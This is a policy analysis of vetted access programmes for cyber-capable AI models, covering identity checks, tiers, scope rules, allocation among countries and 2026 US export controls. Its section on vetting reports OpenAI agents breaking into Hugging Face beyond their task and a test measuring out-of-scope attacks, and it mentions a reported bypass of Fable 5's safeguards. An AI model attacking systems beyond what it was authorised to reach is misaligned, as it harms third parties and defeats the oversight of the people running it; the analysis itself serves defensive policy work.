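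Checking who the user is gives the developer some of the information that the request lacks. A known penetration tester who asks for an exploit probably has a client, and if there is no client, the developer knows whom to hold responsible. But the check happens only once, and it cannot reveal what the tester will do next month or who else has the password. It also favours people with formal credentials. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that vetted access protects companies that can afford compliance, while the independent maintainers of the open-source code they rely on still face automated bug-hunting. This is partly right. Individuals cannot apply for the higher tiers, but both developers accept individual applications for lower ones, and Anthropic names open-source maintainers among those who can get Defense Access.

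When attackers are rare among applicants, even a fairly accurate identity check will refuse mostly honest people and still let a few attackers in. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 10,000 people apply and 1% of them are attackers. A check that stops 90% of attackers and wrongly refuses 10% of honest applicants would admit 10 attackers and turn away 990 honest people, or 11 for every attacker it stops. The developer therefore needs a quick way to correct wrong refusals, and it has to keep monitoring the people it approves.

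The third option is to restrict the output users can receive. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that a malicious user with direct access can try to steer the model towards harm, but one who can receive only a patch or a security alert has far less opportunity to do so. Since August, customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plans have been able to have Claude Mythos 5 scan their code. They receive a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes, but cannot ask for an exploit. This allows many more organisations to benefit without each going through full vetting. The method depends on users scanning only code they own, because an attacker could exploit a list of flaws in somebody else's program. It also limits users to the tasks the product's makers anticipated, so it is poorly suited to an investigator with an unusual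 problem.

The companies use a user's identity to decide how strictly to filter requests. According to Cycode, a security vendor that has joined the CVP, vetting can unlock high-risk dual uses such as exploiting a flaw, but never prohibited uses such as writing ransomware. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Combining the two checks makes sense because the identity check cannot detect a hijacked account, and the filter cannot verify whether a client has signed a contract.

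Neither check deals with a model that exceeds its instructions. In July, agents that OpenAI was running in its own test environments broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face while pursuing an assigned task. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the targets a researcher has authorised, and built a test that places a hard assignment among other services that are deliberately easy to break into. Riley reports that, without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked one of those services in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. With the instructions, GPT-6 Cyber's rate fell to zero. An honest, approved user could have set off any of those attacks, so a programme for AI agents has to vet the agent as well as the user.

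### From application to approval

Applicants must first prove who they are. Anthropic asks an individual for a physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number, and one of its account owners or administrators submits a single application for everyone. OpenAI likewise requires an enterprise administrator to submit the application. Verifying an organisation is faster, and the organisation can discipline its staff, but the developer then relies on it to control who logs in. Verifying individuals ties each account to one person but requires many more checks.

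Applicants must next show that their work is legitimate. Defense Access requires only a description of the work, while Red Team Access requires proof from lists that Anthropic publishes. A testing firm needs one item, such as an industry accreditation or recent credit for finding a flaw in the public CVE catalogue. A smaller firm without one can instead qualify with a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent report or client reference. A company's in-house team must document the company's security programme, confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, and supply certificates, published work or a redacted test report.

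OpenAI uses looser criteria. It asks about the applicant's capabilities and planned work, then weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. This allows it to accept a good applicant with an unusual background. Forgers can use Anthropic's lists to see what to fake, and the lists favour applicants from countries where accreditation is common. Lists still seem the better approach, because a refused applicant can work out what was missing, and the alternative route for small firms shows that a list can be flexible.

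Applicants must also secure their own accounts, because anyone who takes over an approved account gains its permissions. Defense Access requires users to log in with multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity besides the password, and to replace their API keys, the codes that let software use the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require a login method that resists phishing, such as a physical security key, and will stop accepting long-lived API keys. Red Team Access adds company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic and background checks on staff. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices. Applicants themselves attest that they have these measures in place.

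OpenAI required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts from 1 September, according to its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), but it-daily's *OpenAI Introduces GPT-5.6-Cyber Security Model* reports that the rule applies to all accounts. The product directory TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* lists single sign-on and multi-factor authentication as requirements for organisations in Daybreak Red. By default, API requests to GPT-6 Cyber must also come from network addresses the company has approved.

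Caps on users serve the same purpose. If attackers had an independent 1% chance of hijacking each account in a given year, an organisation with 75 accounts would have a 53% chance of losing at least one that year, compared with 22% for an organisation with 25. Anthropic counts every administrator of a Claude Console (API) organisation towards its cap, and an organisation that exceeds the cap loses access in all its workspaces until it is back under the limit.

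Finally, providers have to set the scope of permitted use. Anthropic's CVP approval covers an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. Work for customers needs a separate approval for each service or product. In a managed service, the firm's staff operate the model and customers receive only finished work that a person has reviewed. Anthropic also considers defensive products whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output, but it does not yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts. OpenAI forbids Daybreak users to resell access or pass other people's requests through their accounts. Security vendors and consultancies apply to a partner programme instead, and it-daily reports that these partners also keep direct access to the model to themselves. Keeping the chain of users short makes monitoring easier, but organisations too small to employ security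 staff have to wait for a supplier to be approved.

### Switching access on, logging and review

For most organisations, approval alone does not unlock anything. In the CVP, an administrator usually has to assign access to a workspace or a role. OpenAI leaves Daybreak off by default, and users of its Codex app turn it on for particular requests. Keeping permissions off until someone needs them limits the damage from a stolen account or a careless prompt. However, some approved users run into refusals in the middle of urgent work and have to find out which setting to change.

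Anthropic requires data retention for everyone in the CVP except organisations that already hold an exemption, and by default it also requires that people be able to review automated safety flags. Amazon's Bedrock cloud service does not yet support this review, so only organisations with the exemption can use the programme there. OpenAI's Daybreak approval does not include zero data retention, a separate arrangement under which OpenAI would keep no record of requests. Customers with that arrangement must set up another OpenAI system, Private Safety Processing, before using GPT-6 Cyber.

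LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the CVP as a trade in which specialists accept closer surveillance in return for models without their filters. A developer needs records to spot an attack that someone has split into many innocent-looking requests. But a security team's requests also reveal unrepaired weaknesses in its systems, and a government may not want a foreign company to hold that information. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control, which would reduce this problem while keeping the records.

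| | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers | Defense; Red Team (up to 75 users); Specialized (up to 25 users) | Blue; Red; separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |
| Open to individuals | Defense only | Blue only, with some exceptions; minimum age 18 |
| Evidence | Identity check and description of the work; a published list of further proofs for Red Team | Identity, capabilities and planned use; no published list of accepted proofs |
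| Data retention | Required, unless the organisation has an exemption | Zero retention not included; needs a separate arrangement |
| Use for customers | Separate approval for each service or product | Not allowed, except through the partner programme |
| Banned in every tier | Includes mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any stated malicious intent | Work without authorisation, beyond it, or with malicious intent; resale |
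| Target decision time | Defense: two days. Red Team: two weeks, currently longer. Specialized: none set | None published |

Under OpenAI's rule, an owner can authorise a disruptive test of their own system, but Anthropic's list bans certain acts even with the owner's permission. As written, the list would stop a company from using Claude to flood its own website with traffic to see whether the site stays up.

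### How much more each tier will do

In August, OpenAI published an internal test of how often its models carry out advanced requests, such as chaining exploits, bypassing a login check or gaining higher privileges on a system.

| Model | Access | Share of high-risk requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
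| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue makes almost no difference here because it removes only the filters around the model. GPT-5.6 Sol's own training still makes it refuse, and OpenAI had to train a different model to change that. Blue helps with ordinary defensive work that the filters would otherwise interrupt, though OpenAI gave no figure for how much it helps. The low scores are also a poor measure of skill. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber in OpenAI's test of finding flaws and writing them up, so a team with only Blue can still look for bugs with a very good model.

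Blue has since become less useful because it does not reduce refusals on OpenAI's newest models. Under OpenAI's current rules, it reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but the newer GPT-6.2 models keep their standard safeguards unless the organisation has Red.

### Checks for the life sciences

Approval for security work does not carry over to biology. Anthropic keeps its biological safeguards on in every CVP tier, so even a tester approved to work on power grid control systems gets no extra help with pathogens. Scientists who need exceptions must obtain them separately.

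Vetting scientists requires different evidence from the CVP's, much of which concerns permission from a system's owner. A virus has no owner who can give such permission, so a reviewer has to rely on the applicant's institution: whether the laboratory exists, whether a biosafety committee has approved the project, and whether the building can contain the material. Unlike someone using an exploit, a biologist usually needs physical supplies to act on a model's advice, so companies that print DNA to order can provide a second check by screening the customer and the sequence.

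Withdrawing access is less effective in biology, because users still know a method after their account is closed and there is no patch for it. A developer therefore has reason to approve fewer people, for narrower projects, and to do more of its checks before granting access.

### A small state applies

A small state's national cyber-response team might have eight staff, old equipment, and no security certificates for the team or its members. When attackers hit a ministry, a hospital or the power company, this team helps to contain the damage.

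The team should pass the main checks for CVP Defense Access because Anthropic accepts government teams as organisations and this tier requires no certificates. The form has a field for a registration number, which a unit inside a ministry may not have, but the ministry could probably supply its own. The equipment matters more, because from 15 December multi-factor authentication using a code sent to a phone will not be enough. The team could buy eight physical security keys cheaply, but some of its computers may be too old to work with them.

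The application is more likely to stall over whom the team works for. A hospital's network is not the team's own infrastructure, so helping the hospital appears to count as external use, which needs a second approval as a managed service. Anthropic aims to decide those applications in about a week. Until the second approval is granted, the team could use the model to defend only its own offices. Anthropic wrote the rules with businesses in mind, and it asks for the name of the company officer who signs off. Even after approval, the hospital could not see the model's raw output, and one of the team's eight members would have to review everything before passing it on, even during an attack.

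Suppose the team also wants to test whether attackers could get into the power company, and applies for Red Team Access. Anthropic asks a government red team to name its leader, give its size, confirm that someone with authority approves each test, and supply certificates, public work or a redacted report of an earlier test. The team's lack of certificates would therefore not rule it out if it has ever written up a test. Anthropic does not ask it for the security certificate or annual report that a private company might use to document its security programme. The required background checks, controlled devices and limits on outgoing traffic are harder for an office with old computers to meet, and the tier is for teams whose core work is offensive. The team would most likely receive Defense Access instead, which Anthropic grants immediately to applicants who qualify for it while it reviews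 the rest of their application.

The team cannot get Specialized Access and does not need it. Anthropic says most organisations defending critical infrastructure do not need this access, and reviews applications for it jointly with the US government.

OpenAI has a separate application form for governments. Its scope rule suits the team better, because approved users may work on any system they have explicit permission to test or analyse. A signed letter from the hospital seems to be enough, as long as only the team's own staff use the model. The criterion about strengthening the wider ecosystem could also help a body that protects a whole country. However, the team has no target date for a decision, and it could not count on fewer refusals from the newest models under Blue.

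The team's eligibility for Daybreak Red is less certain, because OpenAI sends governments to a form for both tiers but describes Red as currently open only to "approved business and enterprise organizations". Riley reports that OpenAI is creating a Red group for defenders of critical infrastructure, and the team might qualify for that. If the team were admitted to Red and then approved for GPT-6 Cyber, it would need a fixed network address to use the API, which a small office with an ordinary internet connection may not have.

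If both applications stall, the team can seek other help. Anthropic (2026) launched a Critical Infrastructure Defense Program on 8 October that provides models, engineers and threat research to defenders of industrial systems such as power and water networks. The team could also hire an approved testing firm or buy a security product that runs a restricted model in the background. A code scanner would do little for its old equipment, since the manufacturers usually hold the source code. That equipment is the team's worst handicap in both applications and a large part of why it needs help.

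### How vetting goes wrong

Unauthorised people can get in through an approved partner without breaking any technical barrier. For example, a contractor might borrow an employee's login, or an internal project might start serving customers. Anthropic treats serving customers without approval as grounds for removal, and tells firms to keep customer traffic in a separate workspace. Companies on its Team plan cannot do this, because Defense Access on that plan applies to every user in the organisation. On larger plans, administrators can add colleagues without a new application, but for the two higher tiers they may add only members of the team they named. A developer must keep and review records to spot warning signs such as logins from unfamiliar networks, a sudden rise in use, and requests about systems unrelated to the organisation's stated work.

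Wrongful refusals do most harm in an emergency. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face's responders could not use frontier models to deal with the incident, according to Alex Goller of the security firm Illumio. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* quotes Goller as saying that Daybreak Blue fixes this gap. But Blue helps only organisations that applied before they were attacked, and the later limits on it have reopened part of the gap. Anthropic also warns CVP members that its safeguards may still block permitted work, and OpenAI tells approved users whose work is blocked to contact support. Both companies could show how serious the problem is by publishing how often they block approved users, by tier and country.

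Goller also thinks people expect too much of a model's guardrails, because the controls that matter are in the user's own network, where staff can see what an agent is doing and limit what it can reach. That is good advice for a well-equipped company, but an applicant with old equipment is less able to follow it.

Backlogs are easier to spot, at least where a company has set a target. Anthropic says that Red Team reviews are taking longer than two weeks because of high demand. Delay does more harm in a programme meant to give applicants a head start. If attackers will have an equivalent model in six months, an applicant who waits six weeks has lost about a quarter of that time. OpenAI publishes no target, so its applicants cannot know whether they are in a backlog. They also cannot rely on payment to get past one, since OpenAI says that a contract or purchase alone does not guarantee access.

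A developer can also remove someone by mistake. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time, "in our sole discretion", if it sees activity that violates its policies. This power lets it act quickly when a thief takes over an account, but it also applies to an honest team whose work resembles an attack, as penetration testing does. Applicants whom Anthropic refuses can apply again after seven days, but neither company's guidance offers an appeal to anyone outside the company. The lack of an outside appeal matters for the programmes' legitimacy, and the need for speed does not explain it, because a company can suspend an account immediately and let someone independent review the decision afterwards.

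## Dividing access among countries

When a developer approves an organisation to use a restricted model, much of the benefit stays in that organisation's home country. A bank that uses the model to repair its systems mostly protects its own customers. Its supervisors learn what such models can do, and its staff gain experience that they may take to another employer in the same country. If most approved banks are American, American savers get more protection than European ones, even if the developer did not mean to favour any country. *A Mythos moment?* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, lists access to the most advanced tools among the factors that will determine systemic cyber risk.

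### Who got access, and when

When Project Glasswing launched in April 2026 with roughly 50 organisations, Anthropic named 11 of them besides itself, all headquartered in the United States. British banks got access at the end of April, according to Computer Weekly. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* reports that OpenAI demonstrated GPT-5.4-Cyber to about 50 US federal security staff a week after releasing it. The company also began briefing the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, so that those governments could be vetted and sign up.

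The European Union waited longer for access, especially to Anthropic's model. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reports that by 11 May the European Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without getting access. By then, OpenAI was offering GPT-5.5-Cyber to the Commission's AI Office and to European governments and businesses. Commission officials were due in San Francisco on 28 May to ask again, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026).

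On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in over 15 countries to Project Glasswing and said it intended to extend its geographical reach "much further". Roughly nine in ten UN member states had no organisation in the new group. Anthropic published no full list, but SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, were among the recipients. CPO Magazine reports that Samsung, the phone company SK Telecom and South Korea's internet security agency confirmed they were joining.

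An agency can be invited to use a model months before it gets access, as happened to ENISA with Anthropic's Mythos. A US export order cut off most foreign users in June. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reports that the American companies Dragos and Cisco kept the preview while ENISA was shut out. On 1 July the Commission said Anthropic's invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access" (MLex, *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access*, 2026). It confirmed only in September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, and the agency still lacked the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. A negotiator should therefore ask for a date when staff can log in, and for terms covering later versions.

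OpenAI has since made a much firmer promise to governments in its home country. In *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), it committed to approving every verified federal, state, local and tribal government body in the United States for Daybreak Blue, at half the usual price. These bodies can also request Daybreak Red. A week earlier, OpenAI had pledged $1 billion worldwide for subsidised access, training and support for frontline defenders, but that pledge does not guarantee any foreign government access.

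### Complaints from those left out

Members of the European Parliament wanted Anthropic to explain itself in public. Schaefer quotes one member, Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, as saying that the EU must have access "on equal terms". LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* says Anthropic declined to attend a committee hearing on 6 May, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. IAPP's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* reports that the company appeared before the committee on 14 July. Members had asked for its head of public policy, and SC Media's *European lawmakers criticize Anthropic for AI policy hearing representation* says they were annoyed when it sent a technical employee who had joined in April.

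The Next Web reports that euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank demanded access after learning that Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks rely on, while no European institution could see the findings. Each extra reader of a flaw report could leak it, which is a good reason to send it only to the people who can fix the flaw. But that doesn't justify keeping European banks from using Mythos to scan their own code.

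Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher quoted by Schaefer, defended Anthropic. He said the company may have wanted only the best outside testers and the least risk of a leak, and that the EU AI Office was "an unknown quantity" while the UK's AI Security Institute had a track record. That is a fair reason for choosing one government tester over another, but it applies less to banks and power companies, which wanted the model to repair their own systems. Some European officials were calmer than the politicians. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the May hearing that companies were already using weaker models successfully to patch their systems.

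The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors dangers to the EU's financial system, was more concerned. In *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), it objects that early access went mainly to US institutions and that later expansions did not reach every EU member state. It also warns that foreign governments could use access as leverage. In one scenario, intelligence services use restricted models to hide inside large EU banks while European authorities cannot get comparable tools to find them. The ESRB presents this scenario as an illustration and does not estimate its probability.

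Claims Journal (2026) reports that representatives of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), where finance officials from major economies coordinate, discussed Mythos in April amid similar concerns that financial systems outside the United States were at a disadvantage. Tiff Macklem, governor of the Bank of Canada, said the FSB would share what information it had. The FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, later asked Anthropic to brief G20 finance ministries and central banks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is briefing the Financial Stability Board*. A briefing helps officials decide what to ask of banks, but it does not give the banks access to the model. In an August letter summarised by the FSB (2026), Bailey asked authorities to support safe and responsible release "on a global basis".

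The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has concentrated on poorer countries. *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (IMF, 2026) warns that emerging and developing economies may be disproportionately exposed, because attackers may target regions with weaker defences. An IMF staff note, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), adds that these economies depend on the same global software as rich ones but have fewer defensive resources and less access to the best tools. Neither publication proposes that Anthropic set a quota of places. Both put more weight on training, shared information and faster recovery, on the expectation that attackers will get similar models anyway.

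The AIEONME Foundation, a Latin American advocacy group, complained in a paper based on the April programme that no organisation in the region had access. It also objected to dollar pricing and to having to go through US sales channels. Outsiders could not fully check the claim about access because Anthropic had not named every partner, but the published names were consistent with it. The IMF's concerns also apply to much of Africa and Asia, but they are weak evidence of what those governments think. Asia's position was mixed, since at least three South Korean organisations joined the June group.

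Anthropic pointed to the wider benefits of repairing shared software and promised further expansion overseas, giving priority to essential infrastructure, critical open-source software and safety testers. Schaefer also reports that the US government opposed wider access, so Anthropic may not have been able to satisfy every complaint. OpenAI's answer included its offer to Europe. George Osborne, the former British chancellor who leads OpenAI's work with foreign governments, said that AI labs "shouldn't be the sole arbiters of cyber safety".

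### Rules for choosing

A developer with more suitable applicants than places has to rank them. Even if it decides case by case, it will give weight to some of the considerations below, and publishing a rule at least lets applicants see which ones.

| Rule | Whom it favours | How people can abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| People affected by a failure | Global software vendors, large banks and populous countries | Applicants count every indirect user, and several claim the same people |
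| Need | Organisations with old systems, few staff and no other protection | Applicants exaggerate their weakness or put off repairs they could afford |
| Ability to use and protect the model | Rich organisations with large security teams | The developer sets requirements that its existing customers already meet |
| Alliance | States close to the home government | Officials use access as a reward or threat in disputes over trade or defence |
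| Democratic standing | Organisations in countries with free elections and independent courts | The judge picks an index or cut-off that excuses friendly governments |
| Regional balance | Parts of the world with no partner | A multinational's local branch takes the region's place |
| First come, first served | Applicants who hear early and have lawyers ready | Insiders tip off friends, and applicants reserve places they may not need |

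According to Anthropic's public account, it based its June choices on the number of people affected and on a security requirement that every partner must meet before getting access. Alliances seem to have mattered too. Computer Weekly reports that chief executive Dario Amodei spoke of working with officials to defend the United States and its allies, and OpenAI briefed the Five Eyes before it approached the Commission. Favoring allies has some merit, because a developer can expect an allied government to help investigate a leak and has less reason to fear that the state will seize an account and use the model for spying. But choosing by alliance can admit hospitals with careless staff and exclude careful hospitals in countries with few allies.

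Democratic standing has a similar weakness as a test for access. A government that jails journalists might use the model to break into their phones. That is a good reason to refuse the country's security services, but a much weaker reason to refuse its water company, whose customers did not choose the government. A better test would be based on who controls the applicant and whether the state could take over its access.

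When a company decides who gets access without a published rule, applicants may lobby it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Lobbying can bring useful facts to light, but it favours applicants who already know someone at the company. Granting access first come, first served removes personal judgement but can favour the same applicants, since they tend to hear about new programmes first.

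The organisations that most need access are often the least able to keep a model secure, because the staff shortage that makes them vulnerable also makes it harder for them to protect the model. The developer can reduce this problem by treating security as a minimum requirement. Once an applicant can keep the model safe, a larger security team adds little, and ranking applicants by team size would give most places to the richest. The developer could also help promising applicants meet the requirement, for example by paying for security keys or managed computers.

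### What the 100-million measure favours

Anthropic estimated that, for most of its new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It did not call this figure a requirement for joining. South Korea has about 52 million people, so its internet security agency would fall short of that figure if only residents were counted.

Still, a developer that selected partners by this number would favour companies that operate in many countries. Most national operators could never qualify, however well they ran their systems, because only about 16 of the UN's 193 member states have more than 100 million inhabitants. None of these is in the EU, where the largest country, Germany, has about 84 million, and only four are in Africa: Nigeria, Ethiopia, Egypt and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A hospital system that treated everyone in Germany would fall short, while a company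 selling office software in 60 countries might qualify easily.

The number of people affected is worth counting, but it gives no idea how badly an attack would hurt each of them, or how much the model would reduce the danger. A rough estimate of the benefit needs all three:

benefit = people affected × harm to each person × reduction in the chance of an attack

Suppose a software vendor has 200 million users and an attack would cause each of them one unit of harm. The vendor has an excellent security team, so access to the model reduces the chance of a successful attack by only 1 percentage point. The benefit is 200 million × 1 × 0.01, or 2 million units. A national water company serves 8 million people, each of whom would suffer five units of harm. It has little protection, so access reduces the chance by 10 percentage points. The benefit is 8 million × 5 × 0.10, or 4 million units, twice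 the vendor's. These numbers are invented, and the reduction in the chance of an attack is especially hard to estimate. But a developer that publishes only the number of people each organization serves makes the vendor look 25 times more important than the water company.

A developer can also overstate how many people a group of partners would protect by counting the same people more than once. The makers of an operating system and of a browser that runs on it, and a bank whose customers use both, might each claim the same 100 million people. Giving all three a place in the programme would then appear to protect 300 million. The developer can avoid this by counting only the people each new partner would add to those the programme already protects.

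### Six applicants for three places

This example uses six invented applicants. Each has a need score from 0 to 10, where 10 means it has the fewest other ways to protect itself, and a security score from 0 to 10 for how well it could keep others from getting the model. The developer tries three rules for choosing among them. The first favors the applicants affecting the most people, and the second favors those with the greatest need. The third, regional balance, takes the applicant affecting the most people in each region, then picks the three of those that affect the most people.

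| Applicant | Region | People affected | Need | Security | Gets a place under |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system company | North America | 900 million | 2 | 10 | People affected; regional balance |
| Open-source library team | Europe | 500 million | 8 | 5 | All three rules |
| Card-payment company | North America | 350 million | 3 | 9 | People affected |
| Power-grid operator | Africa | 45 million | 7 | 6 | Regional balance |
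| Public hospital network | South America | 30 million | 9 | 5 | Need |
| Tax and identity agency | Asia | 12 million | 10 | 3 | Need |

Every applicant wins under at least one rule, so a developer could justify almost any selection by choosing the rule afterwards. This is a strong reason to publish the rule before applications open. The open-source library team wins under all three rules because many people depend on its code and it has few resources. Even governments that otherwise disagree should find applicants like this the easiest to agree on.

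If the developer also requires a security score of at least 5, the tax agency drops out, and under the need rule the grid operator takes its place. If the minimum rises to 6, the library team and the hospitals also drop out. Only the operating-system company, the card company and the grid operator are left, so ranking by people and by need gives the same result. Regional balance leaves one place empty, because two of the three are North American. A one-point change in a technical requirement has decided most of the allocation, so governments negotiating over access should examine the security conditions as closely as the ranking rule.

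### When one repair protects many countries

Anthropic's argument that one repair can protect millions of outsiders also applies across borders, since people in Bolivia and Belgium can install the same browser update. That is a good reason to give early places to the makers of operating systems, browsers and open-source libraries. How much an excluded country benefits depends on what software it runs and how quickly people update it:

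share of flaws closed in time = share in shared software × share repaired by partners × share of updates installed before an attack

Suppose, again with invented figures, that 90% of a rich country's serious flaws are in shared software, partners repair 60% of those, and users install 90% of the updates in time. The programme then closes 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 49%, of the country's serious flaws. In a poorer country with 60% of its serious flaws in shared software and 40% of updates installed in time, the same repairs close 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 14%. Adrian and colleagues describe both of the poorer country's disadvantages. Its institutions may install patches late because they lack staff, and it relies more on small vendors for custom-built financial software.

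Locally written systems are the clearest gap. A tax office may run a program that a local contractor wrote 15 years ago and that nobody uses abroad. No global vendor has the code or any duty to repair it, and if the contractor has closed, there may be nobody who can. Old products that their makers no longer support have the same problem. The ESRB notes that such systems are hard to secure because their designers often gave little thought to security.

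Custom-built software has some protection. The IMF points out that closed, industry-specific financial programs are harder to target than open-source software, and Adrian and colleagues say AI is less effective against bespoke systems. Both expect this advantage to shrink as attackers' tools improve. Adrian and colleagues also say advanced models can find flaws in specialised code written in languages few human attackers know. An unusual system may therefore give a government some time, which it needs to use for repairs.

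Many attacks do not depend on a software flaw. Adrian and colleagues cite findings by the security company CrowdStrike that most of the intrusions it detected used no malicious software and moved through authorised routes, for example by logging in with a stolen password. Fixing the browser does not stop these attacks. A local team with access to the model could use it to test its own network for weak points, so direct access has some value even where every program is up to date.

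Adrian and colleagues suggest that scarce capacity in emerging economies would be better concentrated on the vendors behind payment and settlement systems, where custom-built programs take longer to patch. A regional company whose banking software runs in eight small countries would be a good candidate. It might serve only 20 million people, well below the 100-million measure, but giving it one place would protect eight banking systems that no global vendor is likely to repair.

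## When the developer's own government controls access

Until June 2026, a foreign government that wanted a restricted American model negotiated mainly with the company that made it. That month the US government took over part of the decision about who gets access. It announced a scheme for choosing early users jointly with developers, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, and got OpenAI to limit a release to about 20 customers.

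### The June executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It gave officials 60 days to design a process for models with advanced hacking skills. The director of the National Security Agency, the main US electronic intelligence service, uses a classified test to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other "trusted partners", vetted early users whom the developer and the government choose together.

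Developers can decline to take part. The order rules out any mandatory licence or approval for new models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the president would have needed a statute to impose such a requirement lawfully, and the order invoked none. The order also creates no enforceable rights, so a company left off a partner list cannot sue under it.

The government's 30-day review, which press reports have described as coming before public release, also comes before partners get access, so it could shorten their head start over attackers. Suppose attackers will match a model six months after its developer finishes it, and partners with access fix 10% of the remaining flaws each month. A 30-day wait then reduces the share of flaws fixed before attackers catch up from 47% to 41%. Officials can spend that month repairing government systems, which may justify the delay for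 the United States but does little for anyone else.

The order also directed officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. The companies' first partner lists had included few organisations like these, but the order's help is only for American ones.

### The letter to Anthropic

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos-class technology for the general public, with safeguards against dangerous cyber requests. Three days later, it received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), this included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.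 The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The letter did not explain the danger, and the two sides gave different accounts of it. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a company both sides trusted, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic replied that the method essentially amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. It said that in the demonstration it reviewed, Fable had found a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find.

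How serious the problem is depends on what the method gave access to. Mythos Preview's clearest lead had been in building exploits, so a method that only helped people find bugs would have added little for attackers. The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), cites public reports that the method also gave access to exploit-building, which would be much more serious.

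Many outside experts doubted the government's account. Bracy, in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, describes an open letter in which nearly 80 security executives and specialists asked for the restrictions to end. They argued that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, said that almost nobody in the industry saw a factual basis for the order.

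On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. Access to the more dangerous model was therefore restored first, for US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, while Fable, the public model with safeguards, remained unavailable. That sequence makes sense if officials trusted the vetting of users more than they trusted Fable's safeguards.

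The Commerce Department ended the controls on both models on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. The public had gone without Fable 5 for 18 days, about a tenth of a six-month head start. Some foreign defenders, including the EU's cybersecurity agency, waited much longer for Mythos 5.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol

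On the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners instead of the public. OpenAI said it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities, and was limiting the launch at the government's request. It did not believe "this kind of government access process" should become "the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from users.

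OpenAI said only that it had told the government about the partners' participation. News reports described a larger role for officials. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported roughly 20 approved customers, and The Next Web (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the government approved them one by one.

OpenAI also said that Sol did not cross its own risk threshold, so the government was applying a stricter or different standard. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, evaluated the model, and Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

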